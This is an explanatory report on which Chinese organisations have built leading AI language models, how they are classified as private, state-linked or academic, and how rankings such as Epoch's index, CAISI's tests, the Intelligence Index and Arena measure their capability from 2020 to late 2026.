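# Which organisations have driven frontier AI in China, and how their efficiency is measured

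## What kinds of organisation build advanced AI in China?

Frontier AI in China means the development by Chinese organisations of artificial intelligence models that are at or near the highest level of capability when released. Since 2020 the main effort has gone into large language models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. The developers are unusually varied. They include internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, start-ups, a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, companies founded by university researchers, government-backed institutes, and the state-owned telephone operators.

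The field is narrower in the United States than in China. In a Fortune commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the contest at the top as one among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and names fifteen Chinese companies with their own models. Gul suggests that for the United States to look similar, AT&T, Stanford and Uber Eats would all have to be building competitive models. Gul also puts the number of competitive Chinese developers in the "dozens", which is hard to check because it depends on what counts as competitive, and therefore on how developers train and test their models.

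### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

The first stage is pre-training. The developer trains the model on trillions of tokens of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but will not reliably answer a question or finish a task.

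In post-training, the developer trains the base model on examples of good answers and then usually applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the example answers come from another model, usually a stronger one, this is called distillation. Post-training can account for the whole difference between one release and the next. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that it had kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and improved the model's abilities through post-training on a much larger scale, according to Caixin's *智谱发布新模型GLM-5.3 强调模型编程与网络安全能力* (2026).

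Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pre-training there is a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software calculates the correction. A hypothetical model with 40 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

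This calculation has to be adjusted for many Chinese models because they use a design called mixture of experts. The network contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model might have a trillion parameters but use only 40 billion for any one token. Those 40 billion, called active parameters, are the N in the formula. The rest take up memory but add almost nothing to the arithmetic. *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists this design as one reason the start-ups MiniMax and Moonshot could cut their computing costs so much.

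The formula excludes the compute used for post-training, failed runs, experiments before a large run, and answering users' questions. A developer's compute budget includes all of these, and can be many times the training compute of any single model.

Testers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers, or faults in real software with tests that a repair must pass. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. It can mislead if the questions have leaked into the training data, because it then partly reflects memory, or if one model is allowed to work on each question for longer than another. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

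Commentators often use a model's popularity as a stand-in for its capability. Much of Gul's evidence for the strength of the newer Chinese developers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to models. LongCat 2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, reached the top three there by the end of June 2026, and the MiMo models of the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens within a year of their first release. But a cheap model can outsell a more capable one, so these figures measure demand at a given price rather than capability.

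### The developers

The platform companies are the largest. Alibaba began in online retail, ByteDance owns TikTok, Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat, and Baidu runs a search engine. They can pay for training with income from their other businesses, sell computing power to outside customers, and use the models in their existing products. Alibaba, for example, is building agents into its consumer services around an app named after its Qwen models, according to Brookings. Meituan and Xiaomi also moved into AI from existing businesses, though theirs were smaller or less closely related to AI.

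Moonshot AI in Beijing and MiniMax in Shanghai are start-ups that exist to build models. The Chinese press grouped them with Z.ai, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun as the "six little tigers". All six had valuations above a billion dollars by early 2024. They are not fully independent, because Alibaba and Tencent have supplied companies in the group with capital and computing power while training rival models themselves.

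DeepSeek began as a side project at High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. Liang Wenfeng founded both, so in its early years the laboratory could use the fund's money and chips without first persuading outside investors.

University spin-outs are companies that academic researchers set up to develop their own work. Z.ai, until recently called Zhipu AI, and the smaller ModelBest both came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The research groups remain at the universities and continue to publish.

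Governments back another set of institutes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in November 2018 as a non-profit whose founding members included AI companies, universities and research institutes. It had only about 100 employees in 2023. In 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, though a parameter count by itself is poor evidence of quality. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen are the other prominent institutes of this type, and both have trained language models.

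The last group is state-owned enterprises. China Telecom and China Mobile, which the central government controls, run telephone networks and large data centres. Each has developed a family of language models.

### Why "state", "private" and "academic" overlap

These descriptions mix up where a laboratory came from, who paid for it, who owns it and who directs it. For Z.ai, these questions have different answers.

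Tsinghua researchers founded Zhipu AI in 2019, and Tang Jie, its founder and chief scientist, was still directing a research centre for foundation models at the university in April 2025, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*. Tang had also led the WuDao project at BAAI, a state-backed institute.

Zhipu raised money from both private and state investors. The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025) lists venture capital firms such as HongShan and Qiming, two Beijing state-backed investors, and the local government funds of Chengdu, Hangzhou and Zhuhai. China Daily (2026) adds Alibaba and Tencent. State money arrived late and in large amounts. In December 2024, three funds wholly or mostly financed by local governments in Beijing and Tianjin provided 1.75 billion of the 1.92 billion yuan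 Zhipu raised. Across all rounds before its stock market listing, funds of this kind contributed roughly 3.8 billion of 8.4 billion yuan, about 45%.

Just before the listing, however, those same funds together held only about 16% of the shares, because most had bought when the price was already high. The founders and the staff shareholding vehicles they control held 33%.

The company stated in its regulatory documents of April 2025 that it had no controlling shareholder, Yicai reported. It named its founders Tang and Liu Debing, the chairman, as its "actual controllers" because they and their allies held almost 37% of the votes. The Star, writing on the same day, instead called the two men controlling shareholders.

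Each of these percentages applies only to a particular date. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In June its board proposed a second listing in Shanghai and the change of English name, according to *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), which the company filed under its older legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. By September the company had raised around US$5 billion more, about US$2 billion of it by placing new shares, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

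A sorting rule has to choose among these criteria. From here on, the terms have the following meanings:

- Private laboratory: a developer that founders, private investors or a listed company mainly own and direct, even if state funds hold a minority stake.
- State-linked laboratory: a developer that a government body or a state-owned enterprise founded, mainly funds or controls.
- Academic laboratory: a research group inside a university. China's leading universities are public bodies, but their research groups stay in this category. A company that members of such a group found is a university spin-out, and it counts as private or state-linked according to the two definitions above.

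When an organisation's funding and control suggest different categories, we classify it by control, because whoever directs a laboratory chooses what it trains. We count joint projects for every partner. By this rule, Z.ai is a private laboratory and a university spin-out, though it would be a borderline case if we classified it by funding alone. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the platform companies are private. BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory and the two telephone operators are state-linked.

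Knowing that a laboratory is private reveals little about how close it is to the government. Z.ai's board presented the Shanghai listing as a response to "national development strategies", and a company can align itself with the state in this way while its founders keep control. A laboratory's political embeddedness is the extent of its ties to the state through ownership, funding, contracts, personnel and obligations.

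### What "frontier" means

Writers on Chinese AI use "frontier" to mean at least three things. The world frontier is the set of the most capable models from any country. The Chinese frontier is the set of the most capable models from Chinese developers. The open-weight frontier is the set of the most capable models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Customers can use closed models only through the developer's own service or a partner's.

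Most of China's leading models are open and most of the top American ones are closed, according to Brookings. A Chinese model can therefore be both the best in China and the best that anyone can download, but still trail the closed American models. Brookings calls the Chinese models "open-source", but "open-weight" is the safer term, since a developer can release the parameters without releasing the training data.

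People who praise Chinese models often do not specify which frontier they mean or which test they are relying on. Z.ai said in its June 2026 filing that the abilities of its GLM models were "at the global forefront". According to China Daily, Tang said in January that GLM-4.7 had brought the company level with leading international models. Both claims come from a company with shares to sell. Brookings makes a more specific claim about the world frontier, that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and agentic tasks. A company can also lead in only one kind of output. Gul ranks ByteDance's Seedance among the most capable video generators anywhere, but this does not show how capable the company's language models are.

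A laboratory can also contribute to the frontier in two ways, by releasing a leading model or by devising a method that other developers adopt. Brookings credits DeepSeek with a novel form of sparse attention, which saves computation by having the model consult only selected parts of the preceding text. It credits Moonshot with a way of training a model to run on very coarse, four-bit numbers, which take less memory. This is evidence that the two companies invented methods, but evidence that others adopted them has to come from the adopters' own technical reports and published code. A small laboratory may publish a technique that a richer rival then uses to train the better model.

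## Which organisations have made China's leading models?

Eight developers have had the top-ranked Chinese model in at least one major ranking since September 2023: Baichuan, Alibaba, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance, Z.ai and Xiaomi. All eight are private laboratories. How often each has led depends a good deal on the ranking.

No single ranking covers the whole period well, so the sequence below draws on four. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, merges results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gives a confidence range with each score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests on selected models. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines nine or ten benchmarks, many based on office work and programming. On the website Arena, people read two anonymous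 answers and vote for the better one, so its ranking measures what voters like, while the other three measure how many tasks a model gets right.

### 2023 to 2025: mostly Alibaba and DeepSeek

Each model in the table had the highest score of any Chinese model on Epoch's index at its release. The table starts in September 2023 because the index has few usable scores for earlier Chinese models. For example, the index lists ChatGLM2-6B from June 2023 and InternLM-7B from July 2023 but does not score them.

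| Released | Model | Developer | Kind of organisation | Parameters | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan | Start-up | 13 billion | 100.2 |
| September 2023 | Qwen-14B | Alibaba | Platform company | 14 billion | 111.8 |
| November 2023 | Yi-34B | 01.AI | Start-up | 34 billion | 117.3 |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | Platform company | 72 billion | 125.3 |
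| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | Platform company | 72 billion | 129.3 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Hedge-fund laboratory | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 136.5 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Hedge-fund laboratory | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 139.3 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | Platform company | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 139.4 |
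| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | Hedge-fund laboratory | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 141.8 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Alibaba | Platform company | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 145.3 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Platform company | About 1 trillion | 145.3 |

Most of these handovers are less certain than they look in the table. Qwen3 overtook DeepSeek-R1 in April 2025 by 0.02 points, but the two models' confidence ranges were four and seven points wide, so this was a tie. Qwen3-Max led Alibaba's own July model by the same 0.02 points, and its true score could lie anywhere between about 140 and 153. DeepSeek-V3's arrival in December 2024 is the only handover in which the old and new leaders' ranges do not overlap. Even there, Epoch AI gives the December version and a March 2025 update the same score, so the original may get some credit for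 later improvements.

R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is by far the most famous model in the table. It writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Gul recalls that DeepSeek's breakthrough wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks in early 2025. However, R1 scored less than three points above V3 on Epoch's scale, and Alibaba matched R1 after about three months.

Alibaba held first place for about 14 of the 28 months to December 2025, 01.AI for seven and DeepSeek for six. The figure for 01.AI may be too high, because the index has no score for Qwen1.5-72B, which Alibaba released in February 2024 and trained with about twice the compute of 01.AI's Yi-34B. Alibaba could well have retaken the lead four months earlier than the table shows.

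### From Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3.1 Pro

CAISI and Epoch differ on which Chinese model was the most capable in November 2025. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable when Moonshot released it on 6 November. Epoch scored it at 145.1, slightly below both of Alibaba's leading models. The difference is far too small to show that either organisation is wrong. But in its published capability scores, CAISI compares K2 Thinking with three DeepSeek models and none from Alibaba, so the scores show only that Moonshot had passed DeepSeek. CAISI described the improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 as modest. For instance, K2 Thinking solved 56% of the problems in a set of real software faults, and V3.1 solved 55%.

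ByteDance's Seed 2.0 was the highest-placed Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, 2.7% behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This ranking can't be checked against CAISI's series, because none of its published score tables includes a ByteDance model.

DeepSeek returned in April with V4 Pro, which CAISI called the most capable Chinese model it had tested so far. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. For a model with capability θ and a task with difficulty δ, the chance of success is

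p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance and kept some tasks private. This makes its ranking harder to game than one based on scores that developers select.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged it "probably" the most capable open-weight model at release in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The caution is justified, because two of the differences between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro were within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on the software faults against V4 Pro's 74%, and 42% against 44% on a non-public test of moving programs from one programming language to another. Its clearest advantage was in cybersecurity, where it solved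 39% of one set of challenges against V4 Pro's 32%, but CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's figure from only part of that set. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The Intelligence Index gives a fuller picture of 2026, at least for open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and then K2.6 led open-weight models on the index until GLM-5.2 overtook them, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In July Moonshot retook the lead with Kimi K3, which scored 57 to GLM-5.2's 51, an unusually wide margin. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses an estimated 50 billion of them for each token. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date and reported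 that Moonshot published the weights and a technical report on 27 July.

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* reported that within hours of K3's release, Arena's voters preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. But in early August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and immediately became the highest-ranked Chinese model for text on Arena, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026).

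Z.ai followed on 14 August with GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives it 60 on the Intelligence Index, three points more than K3 scored at launch, but Artificial Analysis revises the index often, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. In a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, each model solved 69% of the tasks in a software engineering test when run with the same agent software, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). GLM-5.3 may therefore have led, but the evidence is weak.

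On 21 September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro unexpectedly scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model in the world, Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'*. Artificial Analysis had made its index harder since the earlier scores of 57 and 60, and Kimi K3 scored only 44 on the new version. Xiaomi's model is also much smaller than K3, with 1.0 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*.

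Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, well above the models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Franzen gives its size as 3 trillion parameters, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the public download page for the weights, lists 2.8 trillion, the same as K3.

The latest challenger is Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from 16 November. Alibaba said the model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, as reported in Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). On the independent Intelligence Index, however, Qwen4-Max scored 43, three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026). That puts Moonshot's model at 46 rather than 55, so the scale had presumably changed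 again. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still placed Kimi K3.1 Pro among the strongest open-weight models, though 11 to 12 points behind the best closed ones.

The second table continues the sequence. A dash means that the sources for the ranking give no size.

| Date | Model | Developer | Kind of organisation | Parameters | Led on |
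|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Start-up | About 1 trillion | CAISI's tests |
| Before June 2026 | Kimi K2.5, then K2.6 | Moonshot | Start-up | About 1 trillion | Intelligence Index (open-weight) |
| March 2026 | Seed 2.0 | ByteDance | Platform company | – | Arena |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Hedge-fund laboratory | 1.6 trillion | CAISI's tests |
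| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | University spin-out | – | CAISI's tests and Intelligence Index (both open-weight) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Start-up | 2.8 trillion (about 50 billion active) | Intelligence Index |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Platform company | 2.4 trillion | Arena |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | University spin-out | – | Intelligence Index (probably) |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Other technology company | 1.0 trillion (42 billion active) | Intelligence Index |
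| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Start-up | 2.8 trillion | Intelligence Index |

### Counting the leaders by kind of organisation

The count below is of leading models, so a developer that led three times is counted three times. For Arena, it uses four dates with reports of the top Chinese model: February 2025 (DeepSeek-R1), March 2026 (Seed 2.0), August 2026 (Qwen3.8-Max) and November 2026 (Kimi K3).

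| Ranking | Platform companies | Start-ups | DeepSeek | University spin-outs | Other technology companies | State-linked or academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, September 2023 to December 2025 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAISI's tests, November 2025 to June 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence Index, to November 2026 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Arena, four dates | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

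Which organisations have led Chinese AI depends on the ranking. The platform companies, particularly Alibaba, have led by Epoch's index, while Moonshot has led by the Intelligence Index, where Alibaba does not appear.

Part of the reason is timing, since Epoch's scores here end just as Moonshot and Z.ai were pulling ahead. Another part is selection. CAISI chooses which models to evaluate, and all three in its series are open-weight, which puts a company with strong closed models at a disadvantage. That could matter more in future, because Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max. Epoch lists the earlier Qwen3-Max as available only through Alibaba's own service too, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents the closed release as a break with earlier Qwen flagships.

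The rankings can also order the same models differently at the same time. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, the highest Chinese model on Arena's text ranking was Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 29th with 1,482, even though it had scored 11 points more than K3 on the Intelligence Index. On Arena's scale, a lead of d points means that voters should prefer the higher model with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is just under 51% for a six-point lead. IT之家 warns that gaps within the margin of error are ties.

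No state-linked or academic laboratory has led in any of the four rankings. A possible exception is Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Epoch AI credits the older GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 jointly to Z.ai and Tsinghua University, and if GLM-5.2 were also a joint project, an academic laboratory would have a share in one leading model. However, CAISI names only Z.ai as the developer of GLM-5.2.

Broader counts are consistent with this. Stanford University's AI Index counts the "notable" models released around the world each year. According to the machine-written digest attached to Caixin's report, the 2026 edition found 50 from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, and industry produced more than 90% of the total. That share covers all countries, so China's could be somewhat different. Notable models are not necessarily leading ones. Only five of the Chinese models released in 2025 reached first place on Epoch's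 index, all made by Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Why the lead keeps changing hands

The simplest reason the lead keeps changing is that several developers have similarly capable models and release new ones often. Between mid-June and mid-November 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Xiaomi released seven flagship models between them. When the gap between first and third is smaller than the improvement in a typical new release, the developer with the most recent release will usually lead. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max three days after Moonshot launched K3, even though Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot.

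Developers can also now regain the lead without pre-training a new model. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai kept the old base and post-trained it with dozens of times as many practice environments for long tasks. IT之家 reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, the score on a test of computer-terminal work rose from 4.6 to 28.3 in two months. Moonshot similarly made Kimi K3.1 Pro by post-training K3 further. In the figures that Franzen collected, its success rate on terminal tasks rose from 13% to 67%.

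Those gains were very uneven. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved by only five percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and by two on a physics test. A ranking with many agent tasks will therefore show a large jump, while a ranking of academic knowledge would show hardly any change. Some of the turnover at the top of the Intelligence Index occurs because the index emphasises agent tasks, which post-training improves most.

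Xiaomi took the same approach. Luo Fuli, who leads its language models, wrote that a team of a few dozen people had used all its computing power to test how far reinforcement learning could scale. Luo thought this was probably the largest reinforcement learning run for any open model, according to 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). If the team's own account is accurate, a newcomer with a good base model and enough chips can build a leading model without a large staff.

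Open publication may also help. Moonshot described two of K3's main design changes in papers with code before it released the model, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* argues that all developers benefit when laboratories do this. The argument is plausible because a rival can study a leader's weights and methods within weeks, but it would be stronger with evidence that Z.ai or Xiaomi used Moonshot's techniques in the models that overtook Moonshot.

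Greater size has not so far guaranteed a model first place, although rising model size might be expected to shut smaller developers out. The leading model had 72 billion parameters in September 2024 and 2.8 trillion by July 2026. Alibaba passed a trillion in September 2025 and DeepSeek in April 2026, according to Chang (2026) in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. MiMo-V2.6-Pro then overtook K3 with little more than a third of its total parameters.

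### Is Chinese capability really spread over dozens of firms?

Gul claims that China has dozens of competitive developers. Leading a ranking is a harsh but useful test of that claim. Of the fifteen Chinese developers Gul names, seven have led at least one of the four rankings. The other eight, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, MiniMax and Meituan, do not appear in either table above. 01.AI, which led in 2023, is not on Gul's list. Since mid-2024, only Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance, Z.ai and Xiaomi have led.

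A company can make good models without ever ranking first, so the gaps between companies also matter. At the end of 2025, the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were effectively tied, within 0.7 points of one another on Epoch's index. On Arena in November 2026, the four highest-ranked Chinese models came from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, all between 22nd and 30th place. Dozens of Chinese companies train language models, but only a handful can make the best model in China.

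Gul's view of how open the field is to newcomers is better supported. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model only in 2025 and ranked first among Chinese developers by September 2026. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares three recent entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to train language models from scratch. The closest Chinese equivalents are the game studio miHoYo, Xiaomi and Meituan, whose LongCat 2.0 dates from June 2026. Tencent, a much older participant, is also moving up. Its Hy4 model appeared on Arena's rankings for agents and for website design in November, according to IT之家.

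Gul also argues that this spread protects China against the failure of any one company, and the sequence of leaders partly supports this. Baichuan and 01.AI both took first place in 2023, but Alibaba overtook Baichuan within weeks and 01.AI within seven months, and neither has regained it.

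## What have state laboratories, universities and state-owned companies produced?

The four rankings begin in September 2023, so they miss the years when public institutions mattered most to China's large models. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022. By our definitions, 18 of these had a Chinese university or a state-linked organisation among their developers, and ten of those 18 involved no private company. BAAI took part in nine and Tsinghua in eight. The sample is not exhaustive, and we count the computer maker Inspur as a state-owned enterprise.

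This was unusual, because companies elsewhere were already displacing universities in large-scale training. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) counted 23 models from 2022 with more than a billion parameters in a worldwide data set. Industrial laboratories built 16 of these on their own, and academic institutions built one. Chinese organisations made a notable share of the large models from outside industry, which Besiroglu and colleagues attribute to the money and computing power that laboratories such as BAAI supplied. They cite Ding and Xiao for this, so it isn't an independent finding.

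### The large models of 2020 to 2022

The table compares the main models with OpenAI's GPT-3. A dash means that Ding and Xiao give no figure.

| Model | Released | Developers | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | – | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University, Recurrent AI | 207 billion | Disputed: 40 or about 409 billion | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 chips | 0.6 or 5 × 10^23 |
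| WuDao 2.0 | June 2021 | BAAI and partners | 1.75 trillion | – | – | – |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | – | 2,128 graphics chips | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | – | Nvidia V100 and Ascend 910 chips | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua, Zhipu AI, BAAI | 130 billion | 400 billion | 768 Nvidia A100 chips | 3.1 × 10^23 |

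The table here uses much higher compute figures for ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B than Ding and Xiao's table does. Their table's figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan contradicts the estimate in their text, and its figure for GLM-130B is about a seventh of what the model's size and token count imply.

WuDao 2.0 was the most famous of these models and is the hardest to assess. Ding and Xiao point out that it was a series of models. These included the language model CPM-2, the image generator CogView, and two models that handled images and text together. CPM-2 came in an ordinary version with 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion. No paper clearly describes a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. BAAI announced record results on nine benchmarks, but its researchers may have worded their prompts differently from OpenAI's, so the scores may not be comparable with GPT-3's.

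Even when a model is fully described, its parameter count is not a good guide to capability, because extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model need not mean more training compute. Alibaba's M6-T, from May 2021, had a trillion parameters and took about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Alibaba's PLUG, from the month before, had only 27 billion parameters but took more than six times as much compute. In 2022 Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab reached 14.5 trillion parameters with BaGuaLu, and their software could in principle handle 174 trillion. Ding and Xiao use parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance when they argue that China's best models were not far behind the West's, but their own data are a good reason to distrust that proxy.

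PanGu-α is better documented. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes, mostly in Chinese, to train it. The model's parameters took up about 750 gigabytes, but a single chip could hold only 30 to 40, so the team split the model's 64 layers into 16 stages on different servers and divided the calculations within each layer among a server's chips.

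It is unclear how much text the model actually saw. Ding and Xiao write that the team stopped after 40 billion tokens. But the settings in the technical report are 130,000 steps with 2,048 text sequences each, then another 130,000 steps with 1,024, and every sequence was 1,024 tokens long:

130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 409 billion tokens

The lower figure implies less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, and the higher one implies about 1.6 times GPT-3's. The figures may differ because the settings describe a plan that the team cut short. The team wrote that the model was "still under-trained" because its errors were still falling when training ended.

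There is also little evidence of how capable the largest PanGu-α was. The team ran its benchmarks on versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. The 2.6-billion version beat BAAI and Tsinghua's first CPM model, which was the same size, on most of 16 Chinese tasks. For the 207-billion version, the team reported only samples of its writing and a test of how well it predicted unseen text, on which it did better than the two smaller versions.

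GLM-130B had the fewest parameters of the five Chinese models in the table and the best evidence of quality. Tsinghua and Zhipu trained it on roughly equal amounts of Chinese and English between 6 May and 3 July 2022. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 30 preliminary runs failed because training at this scale tended to collapse without warning. The team traced many collapses to the layer that turns tokens into numbers, where the corrections made during training sometimes became abnormally large. Shrinking those corrections to a tenth of their size largely solved the problem.

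In the team's own tests, GLM-130B scored 0.9 percentage points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 5 points higher on a word-prediction test. It beat Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters, by 24% on seven Chinese data sets. Five percent of GLM-130B's training used instructions and worked examples from 74 task data sets, which may explain some of its lead over models without such training. Still, the team published the weights, code and training logs, so outsiders could check the results, which they could not do with WuDao 2.0.

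Ding and Xiao describe a shift in government support from research grants for individual projects to a "big science" approach, in which sponsored laboratories pool staff, money and computing power. Peng Cheng Laboratory, for example, lent Baidu computing power for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B all used about as much training compute as GPT-3, and each had a state-linked or academic developer. Large collaborations also had problems. In April 2022, BAAI had to admit to plagiarism in a 200-page review of the field that had nearly a hundred co-authors.

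### What the same institutions built next

Huawei continued the PanGu line in March 2023 with PanGu-Σ, a trillion-parameter model (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The team reused PanGu-α's parameters, converted the network to a mixture of experts, and trained it on 329 billion tokens, again with Ascend chips.

BAAI moved towards tools and more specialised models. It released an Arabic language model in late 2022, followed by the BGE models, which convert text into lists of numbers for use in search, and Emu3, which generates text, images and video by predicting the next token. Its data may have mattered more to other developers than its models did. WuDaoCorpora, BAAI's collection of web text and books, held 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English. About 40% of the text that the GLM-130B team listed as pre-training data came from it. But access was limited at first. In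 April 2021 the PanGu-α team noted that BAAI had made only about 300 gigabytes available, and only to certain partners, so the team built its own collection.

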